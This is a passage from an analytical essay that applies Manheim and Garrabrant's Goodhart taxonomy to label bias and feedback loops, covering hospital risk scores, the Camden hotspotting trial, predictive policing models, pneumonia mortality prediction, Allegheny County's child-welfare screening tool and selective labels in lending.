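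A technical objection to calling this regressional is that Manheim and Garrabrant count an ignored cause as regressional only when X is distributed like the error that the regulator already assumed. In the example, X takes only two values, 0 and −0.5, so its distribution is far from normal.

The example fits the regressional variant better than the extremal one, although Manheim and Garrabrant's text, read literally, would make it extremal. This is an inference from their definitions, since they don't discuss groups of people. In the extremal variant, a relation fails in the region where selection ends up, and that doesn't happen here. If the two groups are the same size and an analyst fits a single straight line to all the patients, the line differs from the true average need by less than 0.01 at any cost between 0 and 4. The extremal label would be more plausible if the bias grew with need,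 for instance because poor access to care mattered most for the most expensive treatments.

### Selecting on a prediction

So far, the hospital has ranked patients by their recorded cost. A risk score ranks them by their predicted cost, so it selects for a different part of the discrepancy.

Suppose, for the same two groups, that the model's features account for half the variance of need. Need is then the sum of two independent parts, each with variance 0.5, of which one, P, can be predicted from the features and the other can't. The features also identify each patient's group but carry no information about the noise. Suppose too that the model has enough data and is flexible enough to estimate the expected cost exactly for each set of feature values.

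Under these assumptions:

Group A: score = P

Group B: score = P − 0.5

Fitting has averaged out the noise but kept the 0.5, which lowers the cost of everybody in group B.

Group A's expected need now equals its score, so the shortfall vanishes. Group B's expected need is its score plus 0.5. The gap between the groups at a given score has doubled. A group B patient can no longer reach the same score as a group A patient through luck, so the part of her need that is predictable from the features must be the full 0.5 higher than the group A patient's.

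Group B also loses more places when selection is based on scores rather than recorded costs. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.71, half that of recorded costs, so the same handicap of 0.5 is twice as large relative to the spread.

| | Recorded cost, half of A admitted | Recorded cost, 3% of A admitted | Predicted cost, half of A admitted | Predicted cost, 3% of A admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
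| Cut-off | 0 | 2.66 | 0 | 1.33 |
| A's average cost or score, if admitted | 1.13 | 3.21 | 0.56 | 1.60 |
| A's average need, if admitted | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 1.60 |
| A's shortfall | 0.56 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B's extra need at a given cost or score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of B admitted | 36% | 1.3% | 24% | 0.5% |
| B's admission rate relative to A's | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The group A patients who get in have the same average need whether the hospital selects by recorded or predicted cost, but only because the numbers chosen here give both the same correlation with need, 0.71. The shortfall vanishes because the model doesn't exaggerate how needy its top patients are, but the patients it finds are no needier. If the hospital could select the top 3 per cent of group A by actual need, they would average 2.27. The patients with the highest predicted costs are still not always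 the neediest, because the features miss half of what makes people ill.

Manheim and Garrabrant's second version of the ignored additional cause matches this situation. The goal is the sum of the metric, an overlooked factor X and some error. If the score is the metric, need equals the score, plus an X of 0 for group A or 0.5 for group B, plus whatever the features missed. Selecting on a well-fitted score still favours patients with a high discrepancy, because high scorers come disproportionately from group A. This selection therefore still meets the definition of regressional Goodhart, but because of the bias and without the noise in the textbook model.

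The result depends heavily on the assumption that the features reveal the group. If they carried no information about it, the model would subtract the same amount from everybody and admit both groups at equal rates. Deleting the column for race or income usually doesn't remove all of that information. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race and still understated black patients' needs.

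The assumption of unlimited data is also unrealistic. A model fitted to a few thousand patients gets some of their expected costs wrong, and among the patients it ranks highest, it will overestimate costs more often than it underestimates them, so some of the ordinary shortfall returns. The hospital could detect this shortfall by comparing the high scorers' later costs with their scores. The same check can't detect the bias, because group B's later costs are also 0.5 too low.

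### What happens to the selected patients next

Selecting patients on a recorded label can make an ineffective treatment look effective. Suppose each patient's need stays the same from one year to the next but the noise is new. The group A patients in the top 3 per cent, whose costs averaged 3.21 in the first year, will average 1.60 in the second without any treatment. Their costs fall because the noise that raised them in the first year does not, on average, recur, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the hospital had given each of these patients a nurse, it might have wrongly credited the nurses with halving costs.

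Label bias doesn't fade in this way, because the same −0.5 applies to a group B patient's cost in the second year. Compared with a group A patient who had the same first-year cost, her expected second-year cost is 0.25 lower, but her expected need is 0.25 higher. A hospital that used second-year costs to check whether it had picked the right patients would wrongly conclude that group B had needed the places less.

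Finkelstein and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a setting where regression to the mean would have misled almost anyone. They tested a programme run by the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in New Jersey, which had become well known for "hotspotting", or using daily hospital data to find the most frequently admitted patients and giving them intensive help. The federal government had already funded versions of the programme in other cities. The evidence for it at that point was a before-and-after comparison of 36 patients' spending and a comparison of 149 patients with similar people outside the programme.

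Between June 2014 and September 2017, recruiters approached patients in two Camden hospitals. Eligible patients had at least one other hospital admission in the previous six months, at least two chronic conditions, and at least two further difficulties from a list that included homelessness, drug use and lack of social support. Such people made up less than 0.5 per cent of the city's population and accounted for 11 per cent of its hospital spending. The researchers randomly assigned 399 patients to the programme and 401 to usual care, and had usable hospital records for 782 of them.

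A team of nurses, social workers and health workers made an average of 7.6 home visits to each patient in the programme, phoned them, accompanied them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 per cent of these patients were readmitted, compared with 61.7 per cent of the control group. After adjustment for age, past admissions and other characteristics, the programme group's rate was 0.82 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.97 points lower to 7.61 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a reduction of more than about 6 points, but not a smaller one that might still matter to patients.

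Hospital admissions fell similarly in the programme and control groups. The share of programme patients with an admission fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, so without a control group the programme would have looked very successful.

The 38-point drop came from the eligibility rule. Everyone in the trial had to have an admission in the six months before enrolment, so the share of patients with an admission started at 100 per cent and then fell to 62 per cent. The average number of admissions in the programme group fell much less, from 1.72 in the six months before enrolment to 1.52 in the six months after. When Finkelstein and colleagues used months 12 to 18 before enrolment as the baseline, the share of patients with an admission rose by 29 points. The same patients could show a large improvement or a large deterioration, depending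 on which six months an evaluator chose as the baseline.

Whether this counts as regressional Goodhart depends on what the Coalition was trying to select for. Recent admissions were probably a good guide to who was very ill at that moment. But they overstated many patients' future need for hospital care, because some had just been through the worst part of an illness. Future need is the more natural target for a programme meant to prevent admissions, and on that reading the trial shows the effect clearly. The selection was still far from useless, since patients in the trial averaged about 1.5 further admissions in six months, while the typical adult in Camden had fewer than 0.1 over a similar period.

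Later work has questioned the programme's disappointing result. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) used pre-randomisation data to predict which patients in both arms would take an active part. Among the 20 per cent most likely to do so, 19.0 per cent of the programme group and 31.2 per cent of the control group returned to hospital within 30 days. That subgroup had only 156 people, the difference at 180 days was not statistically significant, and several of the researchers work for the Coalition. This does not validate the before-and-after comparison, since they also needed the control group to find their effect.

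Other evaluators of such programmes have faced the same problem. In a 2016 commentary in *Implementation Science Workshop*, Sunil Kripalani raised it about a clinic for heavy users of health care, whose staff had compared patients' use of services before and after they joined. *Hotspotters Project*, the 2025 protocol for a Dutch trial, addresses it with a control period of two to eight months before the programme starts, so that the researchers can measure how much participants' use of care falls without the programme.

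The Camden programme chose its patients by a rule, not a trained model, so the trial is direct evidence only about selecting on a record. Many patients with a recent admission aren't readmitted within six months, so a model trained on earlier patients to predict admissions over that period would have put the risk for a group like this nearer 62 per cent than 100. It would still have given high scores to many people who had just been in hospital, and their admissions would have fallen after enrolment even if its predictions had been perfectly accurate.

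## The view that decisions reshape the label: arrests as a stand-in for offending

A police department has more influence over its data than a hospital, which can't change a patient's bills from the previous year by enrolling her. Officers record many crimes only because they are there to see them, so when the department sends patrols where a model predicts crime, it also affects which crimes enter the records for the next round of predictions. On this view, the department's own actions break the relation between records and offending, which makes arrest-based prediction a case of causal Goodhart.

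Arrests would differ from offending even if nobody used a model, and discussions of policing often confuse this existing label bias with the discrepancy that the patrols add. Selecting on the existing bias can produce regressional Goodhart, but only the added discrepancy is causal Goodhart.

### How closely arrests track violent crime

In the United States, the police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences, where officers choose whom to stop. Researchers who test risk scores therefore use arrests for violent crime, which they regard as a fairer measure. Beck and Blumstein concluded in 2018 that such arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of who commits violence.

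*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the evidence for that claim. The racial mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys roughly matches that of people arrested. Several studies of crimes known to the police found lower arrest rates for black offenders than for white ones. Officers also have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes.

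All of this concerns averages across racial groups, but a risk score is about individuals. Fogliato and colleagues therefore examined how the chance of arrest varies with the place and type of crime. They used police reports from 16 states from 2007 to 2016, collected through the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System. They kept the almost 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white.

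| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had a higher arrest rate than black offenders for every offence, and much of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with a black offender and only 5 per cent of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the state's figure for black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

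Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for low arrest rates in such places. The police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data contain almost nothing about cooperation, so the researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

Either way, the label depends heavily on location. Suppose one man in Nashville and another in Memphis each have a 40 per cent chance of committing a simple assault that comes to police attention. At those cities' arrest rates, their chances of arrest are about 22 and 10 per cent respectively. A model trained on arrests, with features that reveal the city, would rate the man in Memphis as less than half as risky as the man in Nashville. The label also depends on the type of crime. Because so few rapes lead to an arrest, a score trained on arrests may understate the risk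 from sex offenders.

The team also fitted a logistic regression to test whether race still mattered after accounting for weapons, injuries, the victim's relationship to the offender, and other circumstances. When the victim was white, white offenders were typically more likely to be arrested. This association was weaker or reversed when the victim was black, so no single correction for race would repair the label.

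The study's 16 states may not represent the country, and the records mostly count Hispanic people as white. A wrongful arrest appears in the data as a solved crime. The most serious limit is that the study covers only crimes the police knew about. According to the national survey of crime victims, people reported about two in five violent incidents to the police in 2019. If about half of those reports led to an arrest, then about one in five violent incidents did. The older claim may still hold roughly for racial averages, but Fogliato and colleagues give good reason to doubt arrest as a measure of what a particular person has done.

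### The argument over the cost of fairness

The direction of this bias matters for a current legal argument about fairness constraints, which are rules that make a model treat groups alike by some chosen measure. Critics say these constraints reduce accuracy and so leave more dangerous people free. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the critics measure accuracy by how well a model predicts rearrest. If rearrest data exaggerate the risk from black defendants, a constraint that lowers their scores could bring the scores closer to actual offending while appearing to make them less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue from COMPAS data that fairness constraints do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

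Their point about measurement is correct, but whether a constraint helps depends on which way the label is wrong. The argument is plausible for drug offences, but Fogliato and colleagues found that robberies and assaults by black offenders were less likely to end in arrest, which would tend to make arrest data understate those offenders' risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data exist only on arrests. Victim surveys provide some independent evidence about violent crime, although they can't cover crimes without a victim to interview.

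Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that models such as COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their training data. If so, this happens when the model is fitted, before any court acts on a score, so it isn't causal Goodhart.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Few people call the police to report their own drug use, so police records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers go. Health surveys provide a separate estimate of how many people use drugs. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared the two sources for Oakland, California. They simulated a population with the city's demographics and used a 2011 national survey to estimate the number of drug users in each grid square.

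Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system later known as Geolitica, on the city's drug records. It treats crimes rather like earthquakes, which tend to be followed by aftershocks nearby. The predicted crime rate in a square at time t is

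λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over earlier recorded crimes at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The algorithm doesn't use race or any other personal information.

For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac identified the grid squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra policing. Black people would have been targeted at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups. No patrols had yet followed the algorithm's advice, so the disparity comes from selecting on a biased label, which fits regressional rather than causal Goodhart.

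In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac added feedback by increasing the recorded crimes in every flagged square by 20 per cent and returning the extra records to the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares rose further above the rate elsewhere than it had without the extra records. This shows how the loop could work but not how strong it is, because they chose the 20 per cent themselves.

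In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answers one objection that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crimes happen. She replies that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events. The objection could weaken the comparison with the survey, but it doesn't affect the feedback simulation, where extra records raise later predictions wherever the users live.

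Another objection is that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because they needed an independent measure to compare with police records, and Lum says their argument applies to any model trained on unadjusted records. This is true of the label bias, but the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the crime officers discover themselves, and drug crime is close to the worst case.

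### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe the feedback with a simple probability model. A department has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

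The officer in this model isn't prejudiced and finds crime at each district's true rate. The aim is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in either district, so the right split is 50–50, but the urn starts with 6 balls for A and 4 for B. Because A gets 60 per cent of the patrols, it also produces about 60 per cent of the new records, and the department never learns from them that the starting records were misleading. In the long run, A's share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, which has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The original bias therefore stays the same on average.

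Now suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. District B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent. The department starts with equal numbers of balls. If a share x of patrols goes to B, B's expected share of new records is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

| Share of patrols sent to B | Share of new records from B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
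| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 95.4% |
| 100% | 100% |

With equal patrols, the new records reflect the true difference between the districts. But as the department acts on them, it sends more patrols to B, and by the time B gets 52.4 per cent of patrols, it accounts for 54.8 per cent of new records. The odds that a new record comes from B are always 1.1 times the odds that a patrol goes there, so the department keeps increasing B's share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the limit, B gets every patrol.

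Approaching that limit can take a very long time. If we ignore chance and start the urn with 100 balls for each district, B's share reaches 60 per cent only when the urn contains about 14,400 balls. That would take roughly 370 years at one patrol a day, or a little under four years at a hundred a day. The drift is faster when the urn contains fewer balls, because each new ball changes the shares more. A model that discards or discounts old records, as PredPol does, is therefore more vulnerable.

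Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland figures, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of removal each day to imitate this forgetting. The two districts with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Their estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100 per cent.

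When the researchers simulated a year of PredPol itself 300 times, the split of patrols varied widely from run to run and didn't converge on the correct figure. The researchers also tested a correction that discards some of the records from heavily patrolled districts.

### Why the loop is causal Goodhart

Ensign and colleagues don't use the four-way taxonomy, so placing their model in it means arguing from the definitions. The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification is intervening on an intermediary between goal and metric, like the insurer's fixed number of doctor's visits. Here the intermediary is detection, since an offence is recorded only if somebody detects it, and a department changes the chance of that by moving its officers.

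The urn most closely resembles the insurer's case when a district has lost all its patrols. That district produces no new records, whether its true crime rate is 1 per cent or 30 per cent. In the district that still has patrols, more crime still produces more records. The department therefore can't use the records to compare crime between the two districts, which it needs to do to decide where to send patrols.

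Predictive policing can fit this variant even if the police aren't trying to raise the number of recorded crimes. Manheim and Garrabrant do describe a regulator who intervenes to maximise a metric, but their short definition requires only that the regulator's action cause the collapse. The department also applies optimisation pressure, because it sends officers to the places with the highest predicted rates.

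A better objection is that patrols can deter crime as well as detect it. If officers prevent more crimes in a district than they uncover, its records will fall and the model will send fewer patrols there, which prevents a runaway feedback loop. The urn model leaves out deterrence. But the records would still be unreliable with deterrence, because a fall in recorded crime could mean either that the patrols were working or that the district had never needed them.

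### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call predictions that change the data they are later judged on performative prediction. Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. In a performative setting, the distribution D(θ) depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. A model with parameters θ* is called performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

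θ* = the θ that minimises E[loss(θ; z)], where z is drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining such a model produces the same model. This is reassuring only about how well the model predicts the label, because the formula does not include the goal. In the urn with equal crime rates, every split of patrols is stable. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, about 90 per cent of new records come from A, as the model predicts.

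Ensign and colleagues expect similar problems in hiring, lending, college admissions and recidivism prediction, because in each the decision determines whose outcomes the organisation sees. The theory also covers predictions that change the outcome itself, such as when a prediction leads police to send a patrol that prevents a crime.

### Crimes that residents report

Officers discover little of the crime that gets recorded, which is the strongest argument against a runaway loop. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80 per cent of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers at the scene report about 6 per cent. A burglary victim can call the police regardless of where officers are patrolling.

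Ensign and colleagues extended the urn to include these calls, assuming that residents report crime at the true rate. They gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight. For the two busiest Oakland districts, their formula then gives the busier one 59.9 per cent of patrols in the long run. This is above the correct share of 56.7 per cent but far below 100 per cent. If discovered crimes get only 7 per cent of the weight, about the ratio of 6 to 80, the long-run share is 56.9 per cent.

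Ensign and colleagues stress that reports can weaken the loop but not remove it, and PredPol still seemed vulnerable to it in their simulations with many reported incidents. In the urn model, however, the remaining error is very small for crimes that residents usually report. The loop therefore matters mainly for offences that officers find by looking, such as drug possession.

Calls from residents are also biased, because people in some districts are less willing to contact the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They simulated crimes in Bogotá from each district's victimisation rate, then removed those that victims there would be unlikely to report. Models trained on the remaining crimes predicted too few hotspots in districts with low reporting, whatever the actual level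 of crime.

Their simulation included no patrols, so the error comes from label bias, not a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac worry about neighbourhoods that get too many police, whereas a Bogotá district that rarely reports crime would get too few police. Replacing arrests with victims' reports would therefore reduce the causal problem but leave a regressional one, possibly with the opposite effect on poor neighbourhoods.

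### What happened in Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac did not use predictions that a police department had acted on. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, noted that few independent studies of predictive policing software exist because its makers haven't released their raw data.

The closest thing to a direct test is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map marked with twenty boxes, 500 feet on each side, and were asked to patrol them when they had time. A random draw decided whether that day's map came from the earthquake-style algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

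Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the shares of arrested people who were black, Latino or white. The total number of arrests in each division also hardly changed.

Police made many more arrests inside the boxes on days when the algorithm chose them. The number rose from 33 to 61 in the Foothill division, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. But the boxes the algorithm chose also had two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in Southwest, not significantly different in North Hollywood, and lower in Foothill, where they fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent.

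This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests much more discriminatory than the analysts' maps did, but there were too few arrests inside the boxes to rule out a modest effect. In Southwest, for instance, black people made up 70 per cent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76 per cent in the algorithm's.

The trial provides much less evidence about feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so arrests never served as its label. Officers patrolled twenty marked boxes on both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, so the trial had no comparison with ordinary patrols. Because the maps alternated within the same divisions, any extra records from the algorithm's days could influence the analysts' later choices as well as the algorithm's.

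Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with. They add that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses data on arrests or discretionary offences. The American Mathematical Society explains that PredPol grew out of research by Brantingham and his team, so their study isn't independent.

The trial gives some support to the idea that patrols deter crime. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts', although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

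### Whether prediction is worse than an ordinary hotspot map

Police departments directed patrols to places with many recorded crimes long before they bought predictive software. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, asked whether the software creates a worse feedback loop than the older method. They used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. In their model, k officers in a neighbourhood detect a given crime with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ, so one officer has a 50 per cent chance and three have an 87.5 per cent chance. In half the settings, residents also reported 40 per cent of all crimes.

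Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with two simpler hotspot methods in eight settings. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven settings and divided police most equally between black and white neighbourhoods in five. Feedback affected the hotspot methods too, but the researchers conclude that predictive policing amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period.

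In some settings, the feedback sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. A feedback loop strengthens whatever pattern the early records and detection rates favour, so it doesn't inherently direct police towards any one racial group. The simulation can't show whether Baltimore's records were biased in the first place, because it treats the recorded crimes as the true ones.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Chapman and colleagues that closely resembles the urn with equal crime rates. When Chapman's team scattered crimes at random across a map and simulated PredPol, clear hotspots formed within 48 days, but none formed when they removed the feedback. The simulated crime was the same in both cases, which supports the explanation that feedback caused the hotspots. However, no field trial has yet isolated the loop in a working police department.

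### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Police forces and courts still use tools of both kinds. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) lists the Crime Anticipation System in the Netherlands, ProMap and PredPol in the United Kingdom, and SoundThinking in the United States. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) adds a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England. These examples don't show how many forces use each tool today, or how much of the input consists of arrests. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, judges and parole boards in the United States use recidivism scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

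Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban applies to predictions about people, so it doesn't cover maps of crime hotspots. Place-based tools may instead come under the Act's rules for high-risk uses in law enforcement, which have yet to take effect. Those rules will require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of feedback, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

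## Outcomes that the decision alters or hides in medicine, child welfare and lending

Police patrols affect which crimes are recorded, and other organisations' decisions similarly affect their own data. A treatment can prevent the death that a hospital wants to predict, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. As with arrests, the distortion counts as causal Goodhart only if it comes from acting on a model, so whether each case qualifies depends on who acted and when.

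### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. One system learned simple rules from the records, including the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

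The rule described the data correctly, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a newer kind of model to the records of 14,199 patients. The model's 46 features covered the patients' history, examination, blood tests and chest X-rays, but not the care they received afterwards.

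To decide who can stay at home, a hospital needs to know the goal G, which is whether a patient would die if kept there. The label M is whether the patient died under the treatment they actually received. Doctors worried about patients with asthma and sent them to intensive care, which helped them survive. M therefore understates G for these patients, even though every recorded death was real.

The team chose logistic regression for use with patients, although neural networks were more accurate on one of the project's datasets. The neural networks had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. A neural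 network might have contained other patterns of the same kind that they couldn't see. In Caruana and colleagues' own model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients got earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this.

In *Misuses of Machine Learning in Health Policy*, Mullainathan warns that the same prediction can be sound for one decision and misleading for another, and he gives mortality as one example. A forecast of deaths under current care could help a hospital plan its staffing, but it can't show which patients would be safe without that care.

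Doctors altered these outcomes before the model existed, and they did so to save patients, not to lower a number. The asthma pattern is therefore a case of label bias under the 2018 definitions. If a hospital used the score to choose patients for home treatment, it would favour people whose labels understate their risk, which is regressional Goodhart.

Using the score would arguably also have been causal Goodhart if the proxy is the score and the goal is survival. If the hospital had sent patients with asthma home, more of them would have died, and a reliable pattern in the data would have disappeared because the hospital acted on it. But if the goal is to know how dangerous it is to stay at home, the new records would have been more accurate than the old ones, because they would have shown what happens to patients with asthma who stay at home.

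Retraining a model can introduce the causal variant of Goodhart's law. In an invented example, patients with asthma have a 20 per cent chance of dying if they stay at home and a 5 per cent chance if they receive intensive care. The hospital gives intensive care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent, and retrains the model on its latest patients.

1. The first model learns from patients whom doctors put in intensive care. It predicts 5 per cent, so the hospital sends the next patients home.
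2. The second model learns from the patients at home. It predicts 20 per cent, so the hospital puts the next patients in intensive care.
3. The third model predicts 5 per cent again.

The first model is wrong because of the doctors. The second model's labels were accurate, but the hospital acted on that model, which made the third model wrong. The third model's error is therefore an example of causal Goodhart. No version of the model is performatively stable, and the hospital would keep switching between the two policies.

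### Removal from home as a label for harm

Since August 2016, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) has discretion to dismiss many of these reports. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the score estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years.

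For a child to be removed from home because of harm, somebody has to suspect the harm and call the hotline, a call screener has to send an investigator, the investigator has to find enough evidence, and a judge has to agree. If nobody reports the harm, a child can suffer for years without a removal on record. A judge may also remove a child who would have been safe at home, and the records can't show the mistake because she no longer lives there.

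The tool's first version gave each child two scores from 1 to 20. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), one score estimated the risk of placement outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether somebody would report the child again if the county didn't investigate. A later methodology report, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), acknowledged that repeat reports had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect, the department's main concern. A second version with a different target outcome followed in December 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

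Removals are probably a closer proxy for serious harm than repeat reports are, but they also depend more on what the county does. A removal usually needs an investigation, while neighbours and teachers can report a child again whether or not the county investigated the first time.

*Prediction Learning Prevention in Child Welfare Part 2* (2020), a webinar by the American Public Human Services Association, shows that the second version flagged 23.8 per cent of reports in the test data as high risk. Of these, 47.6 per cent ended in a removal within two years, and they accounted for 53.7 per cent of all removals. Of the 4.1 per cent of reports flagged as low risk, 7.6 per cent ended in a removal. These figures compare the score with what the county and its judges did, so they can't measure harm that nobody found.

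Before August 2016, people made these decisions without the tool, so any distortion in the labels up to then is ordinary label bias. Since then, the score has been able to affect the label it predicts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the county's guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases, and some investigations lead to removals that would not otherwise have happened. If the county trains a later version on these cases, the model will learn partly from the effects of earlier scores, much as a police department learns from its own patrols. This would fit causal Goodhart better than the asthma case does, because the county chooses the proxy, acts on it and helps to produce it.

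An investigation could also make removal less likely if it leads to support that keeps a child safe at home, just as the nurse keeps the patient's costs down. If both effects occur, the total number of removals might hardly change even if removals had become a much worse indicator of harm.

### Loans that a bank never made

In lending, labels are missing for the applicants who were refused. Suppose 1,000 self-employed people with identical credit records apply for a loan. A loan officer meets each of them and lends to 500, of whom 25 default (fail to repay). The officer judged people well, and 125 of the 500 she refused would have defaulted. The bank's data contain only the credit records and the outcomes of the 500 loans, so a model trained on them predicts a default rate of 5 per cent for all such applicants. If the bank replaces the officer with the model and lends to everybody, 150 of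 the 1,000 will default, or 15 per cent.

Each label in the training data is correct, because a recorded default is a real default. But the loan officer used information that the model doesn't have, and her decisions determined whose outcomes the bank saw. Mullainathan also warns against confusing averages with margins, a mistake the bank would make if it assumed that the next applicant resembled its average borrower. This isn't causal Goodhart, because the officer intervened before the model existed.

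When a model makes the decisions, those decisions can hide its mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that most taxi drivers will default, the bank will refuse them all and never collect the repayment data that would correct the prediction. A district without police patrols still appears in the data, as a place that looks safe, but a refused applicant has no repayment outcome. These missing outcomes don't change the meaning of the labels the bank does have, so selective labels aren't causal Goodhart by themselves, although they can make any existing error last much longer.

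But if the bank guesses the missing outcomes, for instance by counting refused applicants as defaulters, its refusals create false labels. Interest rates could have a similar effect. Charging risky borrowers more raises their repayments, so some who could have afforded a cheaper loan will default. A model retrained on those defaults would attribute the effect of the bank's pricing to the borrowers themselves.

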